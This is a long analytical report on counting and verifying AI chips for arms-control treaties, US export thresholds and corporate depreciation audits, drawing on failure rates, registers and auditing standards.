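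The IAEA sets its detection goals as an amount and a time. For separated plutonium, it aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms within about a month. That is roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that somebody could make a bomb. This is difficult at large plants. If a plant processed 8,000 kilograms a year and measured it to within 1%, the error could be as large as 80 kilograms, ten times the amount inspectors want to detect.

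Chips are much easier to account for than plutonium because inspectors can count them instead of weighing them, and each chip can have its own number, so inspectors can tell which one is missing. Harack, Trager and colleagues add in *Verification for International AI Governance* that chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, because they are physical objects.

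The draft treaty's figures imply a detection goal for chips. The treaty limits a training run to 10^24 operations and allows at most 90 days between updates of the register. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would need two years to perform that many operations. At the same speed, about 130 H100s would need 90 days, so inspectors relying on the register would have to detect the loss of that many chips within that time to notice a forbidden run before it finished. The 60,000 chips that an assumed failure rate leaves in doubt are more than 450 times as many, and could finish the run in under five hours.

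The two figures differ in several ways. The 8-kilogram figure hardly changes because it depends on the physics of bombs, whereas the 130-chip figure depends on how people train AI. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year.

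Stored plutonium is also still plutonium after four years, while perhaps 15% of H100s stop working in that time. Someone who wants plutonium for a bomb has to take it away, but a customer abroad can use a chip without moving it from its rack, so even a perfect inventory would show only where the chips are, not what they are being used for.

Missing chips would also be hard to find. Scher and Thiergart note that chips have few distinctive physical features and look much like other computers from a distance. They therefore recommend tracking chips from manufacture instead of relying on finding secret data centres later. If a nuclear count leaves doubts, the IAEA sometimes establishes the physical inventory again, which Baker and colleagues describe as slow and costly. Recounting the example fleet would mean checking 1,250 servers, which would be tedious but not technically difficult.

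### New chips and old ones

New chips are the easiest part of the balance to verify because they come from so few places. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at these companies' factories could count new chips before any buyer received them.

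Baker and colleagues propose following a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors could ask to see a sampled chip at any time and check its owner against the records. This costs far less than following every chip, and the sampling formula gives the chance of noticing a loss. The sample could leave out customers with only a few chips. The main difficulty is chips that already exist, although Baker and colleagues hope inspectors could trace the location and owner of many of them.

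Aarne and Petrie suggest a register of AI chips that lack "FlexHEGs", secure processors that would sit next to the chips inside tamper-proof enclosures and prove to outsiders what the chips had done. Governments could compile the register from the makers' records and any existing registers. Aarne and Petrie expect very high coverage, because a few multinational companies hold most AI chips in a limited number of large data centres. They think perfect coverage would be very hard, because a government may be able to make its companies falsify records.

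If makers had sold about 31 million H100e by the middle of 2026, as Epoch AI's data imply, a census that found 99% of them would still miss about 310,000. Aarne and Petrie think the remainder could be small enough to be comparable to other minor sources of computing power, such as gaming chips. Scher and colleagues object to judging the remainder as a share of the total, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

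Which of them is right depends on the rule. If the rule is about the largest models, 310,000 H100e spread among many small owners would be tolerable, because developers train those models on hundreds of thousands of chips. The same amount would be too much if the rule bans training runs that 130 H100s can finish in 90 days.

Older chips make a census harder, because makers' records show the first buyer, but a V100 may have had several owners since. Scher and colleagues would ask makers and distributors for sales records from "the previous few years", which might not reach back to the oldest A100s, from 2020. The notes on the book's website also assume that AI chips typically last only a few years, and use this to justify looser rules for sales of chips than for sales of the machines that make them. But CoreWeave has rented out A100s into 2029, so the records would have to go back to at least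 2020 to include the old chips that still matter.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100,000 to 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China. That range spans 900,000 chips, far more than the 60,000-chip uncertainty that the range of failure rates creates in a stock of a million. The opening stock would probably be the least reliable number in the first balance, and its error would carry into every later balance.

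### The limit of 16 H100s

The draft treaty would move chips into fewer buildings to make them easier to count. Sites with more than 10,000 H100e could stay where they are if inspectors could install monitoring equipment. Clusters of under 1,000 H100e would move into shared, monitored facilities, where their owners could still use them remotely. Only groups of up to 16 H100e could remain outside monitored facilities.

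Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because 16 H100s would take two years to finish a forbidden training run. They argue that the limit would rarely affect individuals, because few people own half a million dollars' worth of chips.

Baker and colleagues restrict their own proposals to the use of thousands of chips for several months, partly because of gaming hardware. By their calculation, 100 high-end gaming GPUs have the computing power of 33 H100s, so about 50 would reach the draft's limit. To enforce that limit, inspectors would have to ensure that nobody was assembling a few dozen consumer GPUs.

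Old data-centre chips weaken the cost argument further. Cao and colleagues' DumpsterCluster has 128 second-hand V100s with 2,048 gigabytes of memory in total, more than the 1,280 gigabytes in 16 H100s. It would therefore have to move to a monitored site, although its parts cost only $22,000 in March 2026. A limit that only large companies can exceed when chips are new may apply to university departments and hobbyists ten years later.

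### Counting by electricity and by hours

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips at a declared site, check a random sample against the register and install cameras to detect any chips leaving. They think states could do this within a year using existing technology. The obstacle is political, because governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

Inspectors could also use "power accounting", which compares the electricity a site uses with what its declared chips should need. Scher and Thiergart put the power needed for 100,000 H100s at 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. The 8,500 working chips in the example fleet should therefore draw about 11 megawatts at full load. If the site's electricity meter showed 13 megawatts, the extra 2 might be powering undeclared chips.

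It would be hard to say how many, because two megawatts can run about 1,500 H100s, or 1,000 B200s with the computing power of 2,300 H100s. Scher and Thiergart warn that the method works poorly where a site mixes older and newer chips, or AI chips and ordinary computers. It also can't confirm that a chip has failed, because a dead chip and one the owner has switched off both use no power. Power accounting is a reasonable check for undeclared chips that are running, but it can't replace a count.

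Another method is to check how much work the chips did. Baker and colleagues call this "compute accounting", though the term can also mean, more broadly, keeping records of who owns and uses computing power. Inspectors would use sensors that measure things like power use to estimate the total operations or chip-hours at a site, then check whether the declared jobs account for nearly all of them.

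In 90 days, 8,500 chips can provide 18.4 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs add up to 17.5 million, the remaining 0.9 million equal about 400 chips running the whole time. Those chips may have been idle, which the sensors would help to show. Compute accounting needs an accurate inventory first, because each working chip the owner wrongly lists as dead removes 2,160 hours from the total every 90 days.

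Baker and colleagues accept that sensors outside the chip will leave a margin of error, so a small share of the work could go unexplained. In this example, a training run could exceed the draft treaty's limit using 5% of the fleet's time, so the method suits rules about very large projects better than it suits the draft treaty.

A treaty that only capped how many chips a state could own would need much less verification. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could ignore what the chips were doing. They would need only declarations of ownership and some assurance that the declarations omitted no large clusters.

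### Whether company accounts could serve as a declaration

The audited equipment figures that large companies publish every year can't replace a new chip register. Microsoft's $216 billion total, for example, combines servers, network equipment and software, so an outsider can't tell how much of it is AI chips, what types they are or which buildings they are in.

Book value is particularly misleading for old chips, which may be listed at zero in the accounts while they still run. The original cost is more useful, but it doesn't measure computing power, because newer chips do more computation per dollar. A company's accounts also leave out chips it rents on a short contract, and no company's accounts include a state's own military computers.

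Baker and colleagues list financial audits only as a supplementary check. An auditor could test whether an organisation's payments add up, and false documents would be harder to maintain if employees could safely report them. Audits should work best for new chips, because a buyer of 10,000 H100s would have to explain a payment of about $300 million. They work badly for old chips like the DumpsterCluster's second-hand V100s, which are too cheap to stand out in almost any company's accounts.

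An auditor who physically counted the chips would provide more evidence. The auditor could take entries from the company's equipment list and find the machines, which would test whether the list was correct. The auditor could also pick machines on the floor and look them up in the list, which would test whether it was complete, at least for that building. Either check would produce a dated record from someone outside the company.

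But a financial auditor has little reason to count as carefully as a treaty inspector. A thousand missing H100s at $30,000 each would be $30 million, or about 0.014% of Microsoft's total, which is far too little to matter to investors. Chips with no book value matter to them even less. Investors also worry mainly that a company has listed equipment it doesn't have, while a treaty inspector worries more about equipment the company has but didn't list.

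A company's detailed equipment lists may be more useful than the accounts based on them. If the company recorded serial numbers, purchase dates and disposals before anyone proposed a treaty, it had no treaty-related reason to misstate them. Inspectors could check the opening stock that the company later declares against an old list and any count an auditor made at the time. For chips bought in 2020 or 2021, such a list may be the best evidence available.

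### Registers and location checks

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart knew of no central system for tracking AI chips, only public estimates that were often very uncertain. The closest thing to such a system that Aarne and Petrie described in April 2025 was the records that export rules require companies to keep. Those records could support a census, but they don't show where every chip is now.

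Chips could in principle report their own location. In the simplest method, servers in known places send a chip a message and time its signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow down the area. The result is imprecise but may be enough to show which country a chip is in.

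Scher and Thiergart estimated that this would take two to four years to introduce. It might not require new hardware, but the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies would have to be secure. A year later, Scher and colleagues wrote that current chips had no firmware (built-in software) for tracking their location. Owners would have to install it, and could choose not to. The researchers expected location tracking to work better against smugglers and private companies than against a determined state.

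Location checks also become less informative as chips age, because failed chips can't respond. Chips without power or a network connection can't respond either. In a stock of a million chips, failures alone would stop 30,000 to 90,000 from responding in the first year, and inspectors would have to see those chips to know that they had failed.

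## Export limits and thresholds when hardware ages

A treaty would need inspectors to settle which chips still count. American export rules rely mostly on licences and company reports. They measure a chip by its speed when new, so officials have to decide how to treat chips that have failed or fallen far behind newer ones.

### TPP and performance density

The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). The US Commerce Department office that writes them gives the formula in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025):

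TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length of the numbers

The formula has a 2 because datasheets count each multiply-and-add as two operations. An H100's TPP is therefore the datasheet's 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second times 8, or 15,832. With 16-bit numbers, the chip is half as fast and the numbers are twice as long, so the result is the same. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts. Speeds that assume sparsity don't count, and using one would double the H100's TPP.

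Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, counting only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors. The H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.4.

A chip falls into the stricter of two control categories if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The density test stops makers from escaping control by selling smaller chips. If Nvidia cut an H100 into eight equal pieces, each would have a TPP of only 1,979 but the same density as the full chip, so it would still need a licence. The looser category starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

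| Chip | TPP | Density | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 2,000 | 2.5 | None |
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 6.0 | Stricter |
| H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 19.4 | Stricter |
| H20 (made for China) | About 2,370 | 2.9 | None |

An A100 that has run for six years has the same TPP as a new one. TPP also leaves out memory, so the H100 and H200 have the same TPP, although Nebius charges 20% more for the H200.

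### Thresholds from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the United States began to require licences to export AI chips to China if they scored at least 4,800 on an early version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which computed as fast as the A100 and H100 but had slower links to other chips. A year later the United States dropped link speed from the test and added performance density, so both chips needed licences too.

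| Date | Main change | Effect on particular chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for chips with high speed and fast links | Covers the A100 and H100 |
| October 2023 | TPP and density replace link speed, and more countries need licences | Covers the A800 and H800 |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Covers memory for AI chips |
| January 2025 | Licences worldwide, with limits for countries and companies | Never enforced |
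| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for China below a TPP of 21,000 | Opens a route for the H200 |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote access, and five more countries | Covers chips that Chinese firms rent abroad |

In 2022 the main threshold was a TPP of 4,800, just below the A100's. It was still 4,800 in January 2025, when Nvidia's newest chip, the B200, had a TPP of about 36,000.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

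The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025, would have limited the quantity of AI chips in most countries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The framework is still the most useful case here, because the bureau had to decide whether a chip that no longer works counts towards a national limit.

The framework sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners, such as Japan and Germany, faced few new restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed under a presumption of denial. Every other country received an allocation. The table converts the main limits into H100s.

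| Limit | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| One country that gives security assurances | Up to 1,580 million | Up to 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company, end of 2026 | 4,273 million | 270,000 |
| The same company, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

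Officials set the company limits to allow clusters that were about a year, or one chip generation, behind what they expected the most advanced models to need. Those limits grew eightfold in two years, while each country had a single total for the whole period. Chips that went to approved companies didn't count towards the country's total.

The example fleet of 10,000 H100s has a TPP of 158 million, a fifth of a country's allocation. A fleet that arrived in 2023 would not have counted, because the totals started in 2025. But a used H100 imported under licence in 2026 would have counted as much as a new one.

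### Whether a dead chip freed any allocation

The framework is inconsistent about whether lost or broken chips still count toward a country's limit. In the introduction to the rule, the bureau wrote that chips would stop counting after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale", but the binding text on countries has no such deduction. That text describes the allocation as a limit on installed chips, yet requires officials to measure it by adding up the TPP of everything licensed since 2025. The binding text does include the deduction for approved companies.

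The Bureau of Industry and Security would probably have used the stricter count for countries. The dashboard on its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was to show each country's allocation beside its "TPP licensed to date", which doesn't decrease when chips fail.

Neither passage mentions chips that an owner retires while they still work. The list of losses begins with "such as", so officials could have counted retirement as a loss, though they might have wanted proof that the chips had been destroyed. The framework required approved companies to have verifiable disposal procedures, partly so that discarded chips couldn't put anyone over a cap.

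Suppose a country had filled its allocation with 49,900 H100s at the start of 2025. The table shows how many it would have at the end of 2027.

| Reading | Working H100s if 4% fail a year | If 9% fail a year |
|---|---|---|
| Dead chips keep counting | 44,300 | 38,100 |
| Dead chips free allocation, and owners replace them | 49,900 | 49,900 |

If retiring chips also freed up allocation, the country could swap all its H100s for about 21,900 B200s. Its total TPP would stay the same, but the new chips would need about a third less electricity. Newer chips also do more agentic inference per H100e, so the country's capacity for that work would grow without exceeding the limit.

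If dead chips keep counting toward the export limit, officials don't need to check any failures, but a country that bought early ends up with fewer working chips than one that bought late. If dead chips free up allocation, owners gain by overstating failures. If 4% of their chips fail each year but they report 9%, they could have about 7,000 extra working chips after three years.

The framework offered some protection against this by requiring approved companies to report their chips and losses twice a year. It set out no similar requirement for ordinary licence holders, whose chips made up the country totals.

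"Loss" and "resale" are also odd reasons to stop counting a chip, because the chip may still be running. A country that had lost chips to smugglers could have asked for replacements. Resale inside a country was less of a problem, since the buyer would normally have needed its own authorisation.

### The H200 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy on China in January 2026. Officials had normally refused licence applications, but under the new policy they review them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000, has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and was on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The H200 is below both limits, and the B200 is well over the TPP limit.

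The exporter must show that sales to China won't delay American orders. A laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Exports to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of what American customers have received.

The cap limits the TPP shipped to China to half the TPP shipped to American customers. Both totals count the same product, so China can receive half as many chips. The American total runs from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the application. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the policy would let China buy just under a million H200s, which implies nearly two million shipped to American customers.

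The cumulative cap does not subtract dead or retired chips from either the American or the Chinese total. If American owners scrapped half of their two million H200s, China's limit would still be one million. A Chinese company whose H200s had failed could not replace them once exports had reached the cap. An annual cap would fall to zero once American customers stopped buying H200s, whereas the cumulative cap lets exporters use any remaining allowance.

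The rule is also harder to apply to used chips, because a dealer selling a few second-hand racks probably doesn't know how many H200s Nvidia has shipped to American customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's policy sets a limit of 21,000 on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), but no maximum number of generations between an exportable chip and the best one. The limit falls between the H200 and the B200, so in January 2026 the policy allowed limited sales of chips one generation old. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said in a press release (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) that controls should "evolve with changes in technology", but the limit doesn't rise when a new chip appears. Once Nvidia was shipping Rubin in volume, the H200 was two generations old, and the B200, now one generation old, was still over the limit.

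The policy works best if chips slightly behind the frontier are much less useful than frontier chips. Tang and Tran doubt that they are, because they consider the H200 well suited to both large-scale training and inference. They expect it to help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term, and note that a million H200s is more than twice the number of comparable chips China was expected to make in 2026. The requirement that Americans receive twice as many H200s as China protects the American lead in those chips, but it doesn't limit what China can do with the ones it receives.

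Tang and Tran also say, without citing a source, that American data centres are decommissioning H200s. It seems unlikely that many are being decommissioned, since H200s rented for more than $6 an hour in late 2026 on one index. Their claim that the conditions will be hard to check once the chips are in China is more plausible. Nvidia has software that can show which country a chip is in, but it appears to work only on Blackwell chips, not H200s.

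China was as much of an obstacle as the cap. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland. Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

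American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips shipped there under licence probably already count towards the cap. These chips are in storage, so they aren't wearing out, but newer chips are still making them obsolete.

### The rules in December 2026

The bureau released the latest rule change, on remote access, on 16 November 2026, and it was due to take effect on publication a few days later. The rule mainly adds scrutiny to sales to third-party data centres abroad, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

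A seller now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies based in China, or in other countries under American arms embargoes, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the limit also covers indirect access and applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres. The rule that sets this limit also formally rescinds the Diffusion Framework.

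Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, 2,400 A100s or 330 B200s. Since the limit concerns access, a dead chip presumably doesn't count toward it. An operator that replaces old chips with the same number of new ones could exceed the limit without adding customers.

Customers could also try to stay below the limit by renting from several unconnected providers, as Tang and Tran had warned in February. Members of their working group thought that if a customer could split a job across about ten clusters, monitoring would have to start at a tenth of the size officials wanted to control. For the November limit, that would be about 76 H100s, so many ordinary customers would be monitored too.

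According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil joined the list of countries that need licences, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Malaysia also plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use. Import figures alone would give a gross stock, and power figures could help show how much of it is still running.

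### One A100 under six kinds of limit

An export limit can count either chips or computing power, and it can restrict either yearly deliveries or the accumulated stock. The threshold for control can stay fixed or move with the best chip on sale. The table shows how each choice affects an A100 from 2020, using the Diffusion Framework's numbers where they fit.

| Limit | What happens to the A100 |
|---|---|
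| Number of chips | Counts as one, the same as a B200 with seven times its TPP |
| Total computing power | Counts as 4,992 TPP, or 0.32 of an H100 |
| Yearly deliveries | Counts in the year it arrives and never again |
| Accumulated stock | Counts until someone accepts that it is dead or gone |
| Fixed threshold of 4,800 TPP | Needs a licence however old it is |
| Threshold at a quarter of the best chip's TPP | Needs a licence until the B200 goes on sale in late 2024 |

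A limit on the number of chips is the easiest to check, but it gives owners a reason to scrap old chips early and replace them with faster ones. A limit on computing power removes most of that incentive. It still does not account for improvements in memory and networking, which is probably why the H200 rule also limits memory bandwidth.

Yearly limits avoid disputes over dead chips because nobody has to know what happened to earlier deliveries, but they let stocks build up. A buyer that took the licence-free 1,700 H100s every year would have 5,100 after three years, less any failures. A stock limit prevents this but requires someone to verify every loss. For a country-wide limit without inspectors, I expect officials could confidently enforce only a limit on yearly deliveries.

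Fixed thresholds cover more ordinary hardware as technology improves. The American rules already treat chips that aren't designed or marketed for data centres more leniently, and the draft treaty's fixed limit of 16 H100s would likewise cover more gaming hardware over time. A moving threshold avoids this, but whether an old chip is controlled then depends on what Nvidia releases next. With a threshold at a quarter of the best chip's TPP, an H100 would become freely exportable once a chip with a TPP above about 63,000 went on sale, even though the H100 would be as capable as before.

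The Diffusion Framework included a moving threshold for AI models. Exporters needed no licence for a private model less capable than the best model whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anybody could download, because nobody would bother to steal the weaker one. That reasoning doesn't apply well to chips, because a thousand more old chips are useful even to someone who already has a thousand.

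### Whether officials can stop controlling old chips

Old chips make up a shrinking part of the world's computing power. According to Epoch AI's data, chips delivered in 2022 and 2023 amount to about 1.6 million H100e, or 5% of everything delivered by the middle of 2026. An A100 also needs nearly three times as much electricity as a B200 for the same TPP. Officials could spend their limited time on newer chips instead.

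Both arguments are weaker for a country that can't buy newer chips. Its old chips stay the same share of its stock, however fast the rest of the world builds. Electricity isn't much of a barrier to using them. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering enough A100s to match one H100 costs about 20 cents an hour, compared with 10 cents for the H100.

Better algorithms also let the same chip achieve more each year. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of language model performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, close to the threefold estimate that Scher and colleagues cite for their draft treaty. The Epoch AI estimate covers models up to 2023, so the pace may have changed since.

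Over four years, the example fleet loses about 15% of its chips to failures. In the same period, the computation needed for a given result falls 64-fold on the central estimate and 11-fold on the slowest estimate. The ageing fleet could therefore train much stronger models than when it was new, even with fewer chips.

Old chips don't get all of these gains. The reported software gains for running models are much larger on the B300 than on the A100, although the figures aren't directly comparable. The A100 also lacks the 8-bit floating-point arithmetic that some newer methods need.

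Owners can also join many old chips together. The DumpsterCluster did this with V100s, which fall outside both control categories. Reliability is the obstacle to using such a cluster for a large training run. The Diffusion Framework controlled models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Performing 10^26 operations in 90 days would take about 13,000 H100s at half their peak 8-bit speed, or 82,000 A100s at half their peak 16-bit speed.

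The table shows how many A100s would be enough to match the same model two years later, at different rates of algorithmic progress. The failure times are extrapolated from Meta's 1,024-GPU jobs on A100s, which averaged 7.9 hours between failures.

| Computation needed halves every | A100s needed two years later | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | 82,000 | 6 minutes |
| 14 months | 25,000 | 19 minutes |
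| 8 months | 10,300 | 47 minutes |
| 5 months | 3,000 | 2.7 hours |

A job that fails every six minutes would make almost no progress if each recovery took ten minutes. With 47 minutes between failures, the job would be slow but possible, and a cluster of 10,300 A100s would draw only about 8 megawatts. Algorithmic progress therefore makes old chips more useful, because the smaller cluster it allows costs less to run and breaks down less often.

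Whether algorithmic progress justifies continued control of old chips depends on the aim of the controls. Tang and Tran complain that American policy has never settled whether it aims to cap China's abilities, slow its progress or shape the conditions under which it develops. If the aim is to stay ahead, algorithmic progress is a weak reason to control old chips, because owners of new chips benefit at least as much. Officials could stop controlling the A100 once it was a small part of China's stock. If the aim is to keep some fixed ability out of reach, such as help with building a biological weapon, the case for control gets stronger every year that the chips keep working and algorithms improve.

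Officials could drop the licence requirement for A100s and still require sellers to report who bought them. If officials later restored control, the reports would help them find the chips. Without those reports, they would have the same trouble as a treaty inspector trying to trace a V100 through several owners.

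## Estimates that nobody has checked

Export officials and treaty inspectors would have to act on figures from owners, sellers and outside researchers, often before anyone else had checked them. How much they should trust a figure depends on how the source arrived at it.

### Four kinds of evidence

A measured figure is a count or reading taken from the equipment itself, such as the 220 interruptions from GPU and memory faults that Meta logged in 54 days of training Llama 3. An audited estimate is a judgement by a company's managers that an outside accountant has tested. For example, CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* gives depreciation of $2.4 billion on its property and equipment for the year, which depends heavily on the assumption that its servers last six years. The accounting firm Deloitte audited those accounts.

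A modelled estimate is calculated from partial data, ideally with an error range. Epoch AI's *Changelog*, for example, gives a modelled estimate of about 1.4 million for the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. A bare assertion, such as the claim that data-centre GPUs last one to three years, comes with no data or method that others can examine.

A measured figure can still be the wrong one for the question. GATE's rate of 0.3 a year, for example, was a poor interpretation of Titan's measured failure records. A measured figure can also become a modelled estimate as people use it. Shilov's 9% annual failure rate is modelled from the 220 faults that Meta measured, and it has no error range.

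### Where "one to three years" came from

In October 2024, Tech Fund, a pseudonymous investor on X, posted a screenshot of what looks like an interview with a "GenAI principal architect" at Google. The architect said of heavily used GPUs, "I think the lifespan will be three years at most", but added that operators could expect five years with lighter use.

Goedecke traced the claim to this post. Some similar screenshots on the account came from Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer questions, so he suspects this one did too. He accepts that the speaker probably had the job described. But people paid for their expertise have a reason to sound certain about things they don't know, and he thinks an architect who knew Google's actual failure rate would have quoted it.

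Shilov, who reported the claim for Tom's Hardware, could not verify the speaker's name. He still thought the claim had merit, because a chip that gives off 700 watts of heat is under real stress. But the Meta figures he included are evidence against it. Even if every GPU and memory fault had destroyed a chip, about three-quarters of the chips would still have been working after three years.

TrendForce's *Datacenter GPUs May Have an Astonishingly Short Lifespan* (2024) repeated the story on 31 October. Google then denied it. Network World's *Do data center CPUs have shorter lifespans?* reports a Google spokesperson's statement that the comments were inaccurate and that the company's experience with Nvidia GPUs was "consistent with industry standards". The denial is also unsupported, because it included no failure rate, and Google has a commercial interest in the matter because it rents out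 these GPUs. But it comes from a named company that has the records. The Network World article treats the original claim as speculation and notes that no data-centre customers had reported early failures.

Later versions left out most of these doubts. Kshirsagar used a life of one to three years in his calculations, although two months later, in his second post for Princeton CITP, he called his claim about short lifespans "provocative". BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* mentions neither Google's denial nor the failure to verify the speaker. It calculates that one data centre may use up 300,000 GPUs in the lifetime of a single gaming PC. Tom's Hardware, Princeton and BGR all rely on the same unnamed person for the claim, so they are not three independent sources.

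The claim has some indirect support. Heat ages electronics, and Network World's writer had heard of gamers whose second-hand graphics cards failed after years of cryptocurrency mining. But the graphics analyst Jon Peddie told him that switching a chip on and off does more damage than running it steadily, because the temperature changes strain its connections.

As a statement about physical life, the claim is wrong, as older fleets such as Amazon's A100s show.

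A three-year economic life is a more reasonable claim. Fortune (2026) quotes an investor named Brightman, who estimates that an H100 makes $36,000 in its second year and loses more than $4,400 in its fourth. He counts the purchase cost against each year's revenue, so a chip can lose money by his measure and still be worth running. The loss also hasn't appeared at recent prices. At October's rent, an H100 from early 2023 earns about $21,000 a year after running costs, while a sixth of the combined price of the chip and its share of a server is about $7,000.

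Goedecke adds that a short economic life depends on owners having the money to upgrade. If money became scarce, they would keep their old chips running. He also thinks the one-to-three-year claim is popular because it suits AI sceptics. That may be true, but the case against the claim doesn't depend on it.

### How an auditor tests a six-year life

American auditors follow standards set by their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its standard on estimates, *AS 2501*, lets auditors use any of three approaches, alone or together. The international standard, summarised in IFAC's *ISA 540 (Revised)*, has the same three. It also requires auditors not to design tests that favour evidence supporting the managers' figure.

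**Testing the company's own work.** The auditor checks the method, the data and the main assumptions behind the estimate. For the example fleet, the auditor could ask for failure records and the retirement dates of older servers, then check that the records are complete. A list of retired servers alone would give too short a life, as Titan's dead cards did, because it leaves out the servers still running. The assumptions also have to fit the company's other plans. If the company has budgeted to replace all its H100s in 2027, the auditor should question accounts that spread their cost to the end of 2028.

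In Longport's *Is the trillion-dollar AI investment return exaggerated?*, the depreciation consultant Dustin Madsen describes this work as very detailed. He expects auditors to ask for engineering data as well as the history of similar equipment. But nobody has six years of history for an H100, so the evidence has to come from older chips or from servers without GPUs.

**Making an independent estimate.** The auditor can estimate the chips' life separately and compare the result with the managers' figure. The auditor's estimate may be a range if it includes only reasonable outcomes and the auditor has evidence for it. If the auditor of the example fleet settled on five to eight years, the yearly charge could be from $37.5 million to $60 million, so the owner's $50 million would pass. Weak evidence leads to a wide range, which makes it harder for the auditor to object to the managers' figure.

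Auditors can check some estimates against later events, but this works badly for chips. If a company expects a customer to pay a bill, the auditor can often wait a few weeks to see whether the money arrives. Deloitte signed its report on CoreWeave's 2025 accounts on 2 March 2026, and an auditor can learn almost nothing about a server's sixth year from two more months of use. Later evidence also counts only if it reflects conditions at the date of the accounts, so the high H100 rents of October 2026 don't show that an estimate made in December 2025 was unreasonable.

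PCAOB's *Audit Focus* warns that auditors can also anchor on managers' estimates and give too much weight to evidence that confirms them. This matters for chips because, according to Usvyatsky (2025) in *Depreciation of GPUs*, companies that lengthened server lives between 2022 and 2024 were probably thinking of whole fleets, many made up mostly of ordinary processors. She thinks the better criticism is that companies didn't reconsider those lives once GPUs had become a larger share of their fleets. She expects companies using six years to follow Amazon and shorten the estimated life of their GPUs.

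### What a clean opinion covers

Deloitte gave CoreWeave an unqualified, or "clean", opinion for 2025, which means it found the accounts fair in all material respects under the accounting rules. Deloitte says it examined evidence "on a test basis", which means checking samples, and evaluated the managers' significant estimates. It offers reasonable assurance, not certainty. It gave no opinion on CoreWeave's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors in the company's records.

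The opinion does not certify that CoreWeave's chips will last six years. Amazon (2026) lists the useful lives of equipment among its estimates and warns that actual results could differ materially. If an estimated life later proves wrong, the accounts were not in error as long as the estimate was reasonable given the information available at the time.

Auditors can therefore give a clean opinion on very different profit figures. CoreWeave's technology equipment cost $9.1 billion at the end of 2024 and $20.9 billion a year later. Based on the average of those two amounts, using a five-year life instead of six would have added about $500 million to depreciation in 2025 and raised the operating loss from $46 million to nearly $550 million. CoreWeave used five years until 2023, so an auditor might well have accepted either life.

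American auditors also have to name "critical audit matters", which relate to material parts of the accounts and required especially difficult judgement. Deloitte named two at CoreWeave: how it records revenue from some contracts and how it treats a data-centre joint venture. *Beyond the hype*, by Usvyatsky and McKenna, explains that Ernst & Young added one to its report on Meta's 2025 accounts, also about a data-centre venture. None of these is about how long servers last.

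In July, Shaping Tomorrow's *AI’s Reported Profits Rest on an Accounting Guess* (2026) still listed such a matter as something to watch for at the hyperscalers. This is weak evidence that no hyperscaler's auditor had named one by then. Only the auditors' reports can settle the question for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle.

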